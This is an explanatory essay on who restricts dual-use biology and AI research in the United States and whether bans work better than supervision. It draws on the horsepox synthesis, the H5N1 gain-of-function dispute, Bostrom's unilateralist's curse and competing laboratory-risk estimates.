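# Who Decides Which AI and Biotechnology Research to Restrict, and Whether the Barriers Make It Safer

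## What can be restricted in research, and by whom?

Before a university virologist in the United States can alter a dangerous virus, a funding agency has to pay for the work, the university has to provide a laboratory that can contain the virus, and a committee has to review the plan. A company that wants to train a large AI model needs money too, and many computers, but it can usually get both without asking a public funder. No American agency or committee has to approve the training run, which is the computation that sets the model's parameters. The company approves the run itself, sometimes under a safety framework that it wrote.

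Biologists therefore face many institutional barriers, while AI developers face few. An institutional barrier is a rule, review, contract or access limit that an organisation imposes on a researcher's work. Some require only a yearly form, while others carry criminal penalties.

### Terms

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much ordinary biology fits that description, so US policymakers added a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for work that someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Experts disagreed for years about where this category begins, according to *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Carrie Wolinetz's (2024) testimony to a Senate committee. Wolinetz, who had run science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research,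 recalled that every definition either included too many low-risk studies or missed some risky ones.

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. The public argument concerns a small part of this field. In 2016, a federal advisory board proposed calling work that could produce a pathogen able to cause a human pandemic "gain-of-function research of concern," according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Many virologists disliked this use of "gain-of-function" from the start because, to them, the term describes a broad and mostly unremarkable set of techniques. The US policy of July 2026 calls the work it bars from federal funding "dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research."

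Biosafety means measures against accidental infection or release from a laboratory. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or information. Wolinetz draws the same distinction. A laboratory can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, good air filters help contain pathogens but don't stop an employee from leaving with a sample.

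An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information becomes known. Publishing a method can create this risk even if every sample stays locked away.

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back once others have copies.

### Forms of restriction, from mild to strict

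The mildest restriction is a duty to report. Researchers can continue their work, but they must tell their institution or an agency what they are doing, and whoever receives the report may be able to impose a stronger restriction. The value of reporting depends on who receives the reports and how candid they are. GAO found that the US health department told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many higher-risk pathogen projects it supported and with what safeguards. To encourage candour, Wolinetz recommended a system for reporting laboratory safety problems without punishment, like the one airlines use.

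Under prior review, someone has to approve the research before it begins. Reviewers can refuse a project, but more often they can change it while changes are still easy to make. Starting in 2017, a panel from across the US health department reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before an agency decided whether to fund them. Wolinetz thought the process was rigorous, but it was secret because it took place before funding decisions, and agencies treat unfunded grant applications as confidential.

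Reviewers also see only the research that the rules cover. The earlier US dual-use policy covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. An official who helped to run the system said this created an opportunity for "checkbox compliance", because anyone working with an agent not on the list could ignore the policy. She still credited it with making laboratories stop and think about misuse, but this was her impression, and she gave no measurements to support it.

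Containment rules govern how researchers do an experiment, not whether they may do it. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle well-understood microbes on open benches. Level 4 is for agents that often kill and for which no vaccine or treatment exists. The institution and the lead scientist choose the level after assessing the organism and the planned procedures. Containment can prevent an accident, but it doesn't protect against a trusted insider with bad intentions or a reader who later repeats the work elsewhere with less care.

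Limits on publication or data apply when the information itself is dangerous. In December 2011 the federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing two bird-flu papers with their general conclusions but without the methods and other details. It reversed itself in March 2012. Wolinetz lists some practical obstacles to such limits: other scientists need the methods to check a result, open-records laws may force disclosure, and research not intended for publication can lose its exemption from export controls. Even a limit that holds only slows the spread of a finding, because the experiment has already been done and another group may find the same thing independently.

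Managed access means giving a risky tool, material or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. In the United States, for example, the Federal Select Agent Program allows scientists to handle listed pathogens and toxins, which are considered especially dangerous, only after screening and only in a registered facility. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can do something similar by checking both the customer and the sequence ordered. Managed access keeps out unapproved users but cannot do much about an approved user who turns malicious. It also requires a gatekeeper who controls the supply, so a company can apply it to an AI model that runs on its own servers but not to an open-weight model.

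A funder can also decline to pay. This stops work that has no other source of money, including a lot of work in academic biology, but researchers with other funding can continue.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a whole kind of research. From October 2014 to December 2017, NIH paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while the government worked out a policy. Officials could exempt studies that met an urgent public-health need, and did so for early work on animal models of MERS. The pause applied only to NIH's own funding, since the agency had no power to halt anyone else's experiments. Some moratoria end when a stated condition is met rather than on a set date. NIH's July 2026 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept projects that the agency had identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function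 work on hold until it sets its own requirements for carrying out the new policy.

A legal ban applies to people regardless of who funds them, and violators can be taken to court. However, it doesn't cover researchers abroad, and opponents of stricter US rules argue that costly requirements could push work to more permissive countries. Legislators also have to specify in advance what is forbidden. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) quotes critics of list-based law who object that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". Legal bans also tend to allow exceptions. *Restricted experiments* (2005), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids certain experiments with listed agents unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services approves them, so the ban is in effect a strict form of prior review.

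### Who holds which lever

| Decider | Lever | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Declines to do the experiment; describes its risks honestly to reviewers | Someone else can do the same work |
| Institution | Controls the laboratory; its committees can refuse or change a project | Expertise and budgets vary widely between institutions |
| Funder | Withholds money; writes conditions into grants | People who pay their own way |
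| Journal | Rejects a paper or asks the authors to remove details | The experiment is over, and other outlets exist |
| Company | Controls its own laboratories, computers and models; can turn customers away | Competitors make their own choices |
| National government | Passes laws, issues licences, fines, prosecutes, controls exports | The national border |
| International body | Sets standards, gives advice, hosts treaty negotiations | Depends mostly on governments to enforce anything |
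| Public | Votes, lobbies, testifies, sits on some review committees | Rarely sees confidential proposals |

These levers often influence one another. People often cite NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering as a case of scientists regulating themselves. Wolinetz adds that the scientists were under heavy pressure because they faced outright prohibitions if they did not create some form of oversight. Similarly, publishers of pathogen research set up procedures for reviewing risky manuscripts after a long policy debate in which nobody found a workable way for government to limit publication.

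### Why a funding rule is not a ban

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes three ways of overseeing a laboratory: Congress can pass a law with enforceable penalties, an agency can issue guidance and make it a condition of its grants, or institutions can govern themselves. American biology relies heavily on the second, and a scientist who takes no federal grant never agrees to the conditions. The Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The select agent law is a partial exception.

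Universities tend to treat funding conditions as if they were law, because the university, rather than the individual scientist, receives the award and can lose the grant or its eligibility for future ones if the conditions are violated. The conditions can also cover research that the funder doesn't pay for. NIH's genetic-engineering guidelines apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, including projects that a company or a charity pays for, so a scientist there can't avoid them by finding a private donor.

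The federal rules on high-risk research do not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. The Congressional Research Service cautions that nobody knows how much of that work would count as high-risk under those rules. The amount of high-risk research outside the rules could therefore be large or close to zero.

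In one well-known case, a team made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. According to *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the team worked in Canada with money from a private US company. American dual-use rules did not cover privately funded research or research abroad. NTI adds that the rules would probably not have applied even to a federally funded team in the United States, because the virus was not on the relevant list. This left only the journal to review the work. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) recounts that the publisher, PLOS, sent the manuscript to a committee of editors and outside experts, who concluded that it contained no new information specifically enabling anyone to make smallpox. Whether or not they were right, they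 could rule only on the paper, since the virus already existed.

Congress passed the select agent law after the anthrax attacks of 2001. It binds anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent, and violators face fines and criminal penalties. Of the 230 entities registered with the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, 17% were commercial and 5% private, so the law reaches laboratories that a funding rule would miss. But it covers only the agents and toxins on its list, which numbered 68 in August 2024. Wolinetz warned against simply adding more, because the heavy security controls would deter useful work on pathogens that pose little risk of terrorism.

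The federal government acknowledges the difference between the two kinds of rule in a footnote to its July 2026 policy, which states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation (United States Government, 2026). Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that they may later lose eligibility for federal money if they do not. A working group is to explore what to do about private research. GAO has long recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens, but as of December 2025 the government had not created one.

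The same reasoning explains much of the contrast between the virologist and the AI company. The American government most often restricts biology research by withholding grants, which has little effect on a company that trains frontier models with its own revenue and its investors' money. A government would need a law or the company's consent to stop such a training run.

### Where the line lies, and who draws it

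Arguments about dangerous research usually mix the question of which work should be allowed with the question of who should decide. Two recent American proposals show that the answer to one can change without the other. The White House's 2024 dual-use policy, since replaced, would have extended review from 15 agents to the whole select agent list and some other pathogens, but it left the reviewing to much the same institutions and agencies. The Risky Research Review Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would move decisions on federal funding for high-risk biology from the funding agencies to a new board. The 2024 version made the board's decisions binding.

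In practice, who decides can determine what gets restricted. Wolinetz describes a "striking lack of consensus" among scientific experts about the risks and benefits of research on dangerous pathogens. Most participants in the US debate of 2014 to 2017 wanted the research to continue with extra oversight. A small group wanted to end public funding for it or prohibit it by law, and another minority saw no need for any new oversight. Panels drawn from different groups could agree on the facts about a virus and still reach different decisions on the same proposal.

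## Why forbid some research instead of supervising it?

Anyone who wants to forbid a kind of research has to explain what a ban could achieve that good supervision couldn't. The case for a ban has four premises:

1. The worst outcome of the research would be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Supervision makes that outcome less likely but cannot rule it out.
3. Nobody can recall knowledge once researchers have published it.
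4. The benefit is small, or safer work could provide it.

The main reason to forbid some research instead of supervising it is that the harm could be irreversible. Supervisors usually improve the rules after a laboratory has an accident and investigators find the cause. This is tolerable when the accident infects two technicians, but not when the first accident could start a pandemic.

Supervised research still carries some risk. *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, an article on misuse and accidents in biology, reports that human error is the leading cause of laboratory accidents, which makes them hard to eliminate even at high containment. In 2003 and 2004, incidents at three laboratories led to six SARS infections. But almost everything people do carries some risk, so the risk that remains under supervision justifies a ban only if the possible loss is large compared with the benefit.

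A ban is better than supervision when (*r* − *s*) × *L* > *B*, where *r* is the chance of catastrophe if the work goes ahead under supervision, *s* is the chance if a government forbids it, *L* is the size of the loss, and *B* is the benefit that no safer project would provide. Suppose that *r* is 1 in 10,000 per year, that a ban would bring the risk to zero, and that the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The ban would then save an average of 1,000 lives a year, so allowing the research is justified only if its benefit is worth more than that. If *r* is really 1 in a million, the ban would save only 10. In this invented example, people who disagree only about *r* could reach opposite conclusions about the ban.

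The value of *s* is easy to forget, but it won't be zero if other people do the same work anyway, or if the forbidden research would have helped to stop a natural pandemic. So the argument must also assume that the ban works, which its supporters often leave unstated.

This gives a rough test for any proposed experiment. Prohibition is a serious option if the answer to all five questions is yes.

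| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Could the worst outcome kill very many people before anyone could stop it? | Supervise the work and learn from accidents |
| Would a serious chance of that outcome remain under the best available safeguards? | Allow the work and insist on those safeguards |
| Would the work release knowledge or organisms that nobody could take back? | Allow it, with the power to stop it later |
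| Could people do without the benefit, or get it from safer work? | Supervise strictly and fund the search for alternatives |
| Would a ban stop most of the work, not just move it? | Supervise at home and negotiate abroad |

### Knowledge that nobody can take back

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, questioned the common presumption that uncovering and spreading the truth is good. He argued that people easily overlook the dangers of true information because they are subtler than physical threats. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories, distinguishes specific data that create a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from a general idea that creates one even without details. Drawing attention to something already known can also be hazardous.

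A journal can withhold data by removing the methods from a paper, but readers will still learn that the experiment worked and is therefore worth trying. A loud public argument about whether to publish may make this worse.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that existing security approaches in biology are poorly suited to hazardous information. They recommend anticipating the hazard before the work starts, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Only the first recommendation could support forbidding an experiment. The others assume that scientists can safely release at least some of the results, so they fit supervision better.

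In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, and he notes that a technology cannot be un-invented.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of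 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He illustrates it by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, would then have faced a dilemma, because his colleagues would keep publishing unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the secret. A government ban would mean closing university physics departments without saying why, and the students and staff forced out would guess at the reason until some of them worked it out.

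The thought experiment supports the premise about irrecoverable knowledge, but it also makes broad bans look hopeless. Bostrom calls giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising", and thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He defends narrower limits, such as discouraging research into an easier way of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for easier access to bombs. He would also speed up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that they arrive before the dangers they guard against.

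He thinks even these measures mostly buy time. To protect against black balls in general, he looks to intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, and he says little about their well-known drawbacks. Someone can support a few narrow research bans without accepting either, but the bans are unlikely to give the same protection.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning laboratories could each carry out the same harmful project. Most judge correctly that it is a bad idea and decline, but one is too optimistic and goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The laboratory with the highest estimate of the project's value decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

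If *n* groups judge a project independently, and each wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability *p*, the chance that all of them decline is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one proceeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten groups and a 5% error rate, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 groups it is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. To reduce the risk for ten groups to the 5% that a single group would pose, each group would have to err only about 0.5% of the time, a tenth as often.

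This can happen even if no one is selfish or reckless. Better training in ethics might reduce *p*, but the number of groups, *n*, would still matter, and it tends to grow as equipment gets cheaper.

The chance that someone proceeds is much lower if the groups' judgments are correlated, as they probably are among scientists who read the same papers and apply to the same funders. If all ten groups always reach the same conclusion, the chance falls to 5%, the same as for a single group. If they share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, it is about 23%.

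But correlation has drawbacks too. When every group makes the same mistake, nobody is left to object, and shared enthusiasm for the work can raise *p* for all the groups at once. Correlation also undermines majority voting, the obvious remedy. A majority of ten independent groups would wrongly approve the project only about three times in a million, whereas ten groups that always agree would do so 5% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), points out that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but nobody knows how much there is in any particular field.

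Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy, the "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They might share their information, vote, or defer to a law or an existing institution. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a group that knows of three others should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

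The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers each wrongly reject a good project 5% of the time, and any one of them can block it, about 40% of good projects are blocked. So the curse justifies replacing many separate decisions with one joint decision, which could be to allow the work under supervision, but it doesn't justify adding ever more reviewers.

### Horsepox

The privately funded synthesis of horsepox virus is the most discussed possible example of the unilateralist's curse. Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis*, soon after the work was published, whether it was one. The main worry was that the published work would help someone recreate smallpox, a related virus that killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. Almost nobody today is immune to smallpox. A laboratory accident was less of a concern because horsepox doesn't infect people.

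The scientists who did the horsepox experiment defended it in Noyce and Evans (2018), *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They accepted that it was dual-use research of concern. They wrote that they wanted to develop a potentially safer smallpox vaccine, and that better tools for engineering viruses might also help against malaria, HIV and cancer. They argued that skilled scientists could already extract the relevant knowledge from earlier papers, and that the work still took advanced training, insider knowledge and infrastructure that few people have. They had obtained every approval their institution required, commissioned a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They thought governments should regulate a technology's products, not the technology itself. Canada, for example, already makes it a crime to possess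 the smallpox virus.

In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disputed most of this. He noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had its own strain of horsepox and has said it would have shared it, and that the researchers could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they made it. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

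The approvals look less reassuring given that David Evans, the senior scientist, said the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work. He sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, but Inglesby reports that the committee learned of the experiment only after it was complete. Noyce and Evans say they had informed the WHO of their research interests, which is compatible with Inglesby's account but falls well short of asking permission. Supervision depends on the supervisors understanding the research they review, and here the applicants understood it much better.

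Experts disagreed about how much danger the paper added. A synthetic biologist on the WHO committee said it contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor, accepted the concern as valid in his essay *Synthetic viruses* but saw no major change in the risk of smallpox. The paper may also have had a protective effect, because it prompted the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger checks on orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

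On the test above, the clearest objection to the project is that a safer source of the virus existed. How much the project raised the risk is much less certain. But this objection doesn't obviously call for a ban, since a well-informed reviewer with the power to make the researchers ask the CDC first might have prevented the episode. Inglesby himself proposes something similar. He would rule out experiments that could raise pandemic risks without a clear benefit, and require special review for those that go ahead.

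The curse fits the case only partly. The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but a company paid for this work hoping to sell a vaccine. It is also unclear how many other laboratories considered the project and declined. The curse describes the publication stage better, since a rejected author can try other journals and needs only one to accept. Worryingly, the same company announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

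### Objections to prohibition

Nobody can fully foresee a discovery, but some research is plainly dangerous in advance because the dangerous property is what the applicant proposes to create. A ban can cover such experiments, but not a hazard that turns up by accident in ordinary work, where the only remaining choice is what to do with the result. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) uses the horsepox dispute to examine how hard it is to forecast both benefits and risks. Bostrom, who compares discoveries to balls drawn from an urn, with colour standing for how harmful they are, allows for some foresight by giving the balls textures that offer a clue to their colour.

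A more serious problem with forbidding research is that defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Vaccine developers have to understand the pathogen, and the American and Russian centres that hold the last known smallpox stocks say they still use them for vaccine research. If a hostile group made a new pathogen first, a country that had forbidden the relevant research might have no countermeasure ready. This is a strong argument for studying threats that already exist, but it is weaker when the experiment would create the threat, because, as Inglesby points out, scientists could then justify many dangerous experiments by the need to show that the danger is real. The decision should depend on whether the result would help defenders more than attackers, and whether defenders could use it in time. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge this, and will forbid some research that would have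 helped defenders and allow some that helps attackers more.

Research bans also tend to broaden. Officials who fear blame have reason to read a rule broadly, and universities that could lose their funding have reason to read it even more broadly. Noyce and Evans recall that people once saw genetic engineering as a threat to humanity, and it has since greatly improved people's lives. A legislature can limit this broadening by banning specific outcomes instead of whole techniques, allowing appeals, and making the ban expire unless renewed. But a definition narrow enough to protect ordinary virology will probably miss some dangerous experiments, and widening it to catch them would block useful work.

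The objection from freedom of inquiry is the hardest to answer, partly because Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the unilateralist's curse, concede so much of it. They admit that their principle might not have had good results historically, since mavericks whom institutions tried to suppress often brought about what people now recognise as progress. In the working paper they add that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasises the concession. The working paper also discusses the political worry that a norm of deferring to the group makes it easier for groups that are already powerful to act together.

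They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. Past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped, whereas modern science rewards originality and may no longer need that defiance. Or humanity may have made one large bet on innovation and been lucky. The first two replies are plausible, though no measurements are offered for either, and the third should worry both sides.

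A better reply is to distinguish inquiry from imposing risk on others. Unlike Galileo with his telescope, a scientist who makes a pandemic pathogen puts millions of people at risk without their consent. Most defenders of free inquiry already accept limits on experiments that endanger human subjects. This argument is strong for bans on experiments but much weaker for bans on publishing or discussing ideas. Censorship is also hard to evaluate when the reason for it is itself dangerous to reveal, because the public can't check whether the reason is good.

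Lastly, a ban may move the work to less careful places. Bostrom and colleagues accept that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among nations, because the country with the most favorable view of the research is the most likely to permit it. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if all the work stays in well-run laboratories, and 1 in 2,000 if all of it goes to poorly run ones. If the risk rises in proportion to the amount of work, a ban makes the world safer only if less than a fifth of the work moves. Not all of the work would move, because virologists need facilities, colleagues and money that they can't easily take abroad. Governments can also make relocation harder by controlling supplies. Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories wouldn't own the machines. This arrangement would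 restrain a researcher abroad only if the suppliers there followed the same rules.

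## What did the bird-flu dispute show about who decides?

Forbidding an experiment, or supervising it properly, requires someone to review it before it starts. In 2011 the United States had no general policy requiring this for research that could create a pandemic virus. This became obvious when two laboratories with US government funding submitted papers on how they had made a deadly bird flu more transmissible.

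The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds, but it didn't spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The two scientists wanted to find genetic markers that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

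### Who held power at each step

NIH had the first chance to restrict the two projects, because it could have refused funding or attached conditions before any altered virus existed. It funded both under one grant for a flu research centre, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. But it had no special procedure for such proposals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the panel of outside experts that advises the government on research open to misuse, had proposed a review framework in June 2007. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that no policy followed until the H5N1 papers prompted one almost five years later.

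Fouchier and Kawaoka then did the experiments and sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors could reject the papers or ask for cuts. US officials asked NSABB for advice. The viruses already existed when the board discussed the drafts in late 2011, so the only question left was who could read the results.

The board couldn't settle even that, because it had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In March 2012, after considering revised versions of the papers, it dropped its advice to withhold details and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

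The Dutch government did have legal power over that paper. It treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology and required Fouchier to get a licence. He got one, and *Science* published the paper in 2012. Export officials could have stopped the manuscript from being sent abroad, but like the board, they got involved only after the experiment was done.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days. They extended the pause and then ended it after a year, so the people who wanted to do the experiments decided both when to stop and when to start again. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected that the flu researchers had ended the pause without reflecting the views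 of funders, governments or international organisations.

### Prior review, then a pause

The US government responded with rules that moved the decision to an earlier stage. Its dual-use policy of March 2012 would have covered both H5N1 projects, but it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as other dual-use research. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, added a stricter framework for H5N1, which it extended to another bird flu, H7N9, that August.

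The 2013 framework defined which proposals needed special review, set conditions they had to meet, and gave the review to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead of the agency that wanted to fund the work. HHS could veto a project that NIH favoured but couldn't make NIH fund any project. Later policies copied this structure.

One of the seven conditions was that no safer method could answer the same question. Another was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein, who worked on biosecurity in the White House science office around 2017, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. Studying a virus that is very unlikely to arise in nature offers little protection, and such a virus could probably cause a pandemic only if it escaped from the research programme that made it or was stolen.

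In 2014 staff at the government's own laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that they should have inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but these laboratories should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because research often has unexpected results.

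On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for work that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The early MERS work continued under an exemption for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

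The clearest effect of the pause was delay. In 2018, HHS reviewed two of the frozen projects and approved both after changes meant to raise their benefits and lower their risks. The pause may have made that work safer, but it didn't prevent it. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that a long moratorium would make important research more likely to go undone or move elsewhere, but this was a prediction rather than a count of lost projects.

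Whether the delay was worth it depends on how dangerous the research was, and experts disagreed about that by a factor of millions.

### The risk calculation

In December 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby later criticised the horsepox synthesis. They multiplied three numbers:

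expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths if it does

They estimated the chance of an infection from the records of American laboratories that handled listed dangerous agents. Staff at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest level, had caught four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. A check using the level 3 laboratories of NIH's infectious-disease institute found three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

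One simulation gave a 10% to 20% chance that a transmissible flu virus would escape control after infecting a laboratory worker. Simpler models gave chances from 5% to 60%. If a laboratory has a 0.2% chance of such an infection each year, this wider range implies a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that it causes a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new flu strain would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. These assumptions give a toll of about 17 million deaths (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01) to 1.6 billion (0.38 × 7 billion × 0.6). Lipsitch and Inglesby had first published a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrected to 20 million to 1.6 billion.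 With the corrected range, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

The top of this range is 800 times the bottom, mostly because the assumed death rate varies sixtyfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers and listed reasons the estimates might be wrong. The risk could be lower because laboratories that did this research often had better than standard level 3 containment, and a virus that spread among ferrets might not spread among people. It could be higher because laboratories in some other countries might be less careful than American ones, and the data on working time included laboratories at other safety levels, which would make the infection rate look too low.

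### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same method but changed the inputs to fit his own laboratory. He concluded that someone there would catch the virus and pass it on far less than once every 33 billion years. He noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old and called the risk negligible.

For a laboratory like Fouchier's, with ten authorised staff, his figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. This difference is a factor of about 2,000 from the infection rate, multiplied by about 20,000 from the chance of spread. The table shows how much each of his changes contributes. The replies are from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

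| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | His basis | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | US laboratories had reported none, so he used "fewer than one" instead of four | Too little data to show a lower rate, and many infections go unreported |
| Counts per person, for ten people | 3.4 | The average laboratory in the data had about 34 people with access | Some people with access spend little time inside |
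| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | His assumption | Arbitrary |
| Vaccinates staff | 3 | 65% efficacy against ordinary flu | May fail against an altered virus, and the original infection rate partly reflects vaccination |
| Gives antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy | Same objections, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Assumes infected staff shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, based on studies of immunity and treatment | Probably 5 to 8, if treatment is prompt |
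| Quarantines exposed staff | 100 | They would meet one person or nobody, instead of about 100 | No data, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Assumes the virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | It spread less well in ferrets than human flu does | Undercuts the reason for the experiments |

Most of the gap comes from three round numbers: the 10 for better containment and the two 100s for reduced spread. Together they divide the risk by 100,000. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier admitted that nobody knew exactly how well individual biosafety measures work, but he called his estimates conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that his extra precautions should lower the estimated risk and wanted impartial assessors to decide by how much.

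The factor of 4 is also doubtful. If a laboratory system has no infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

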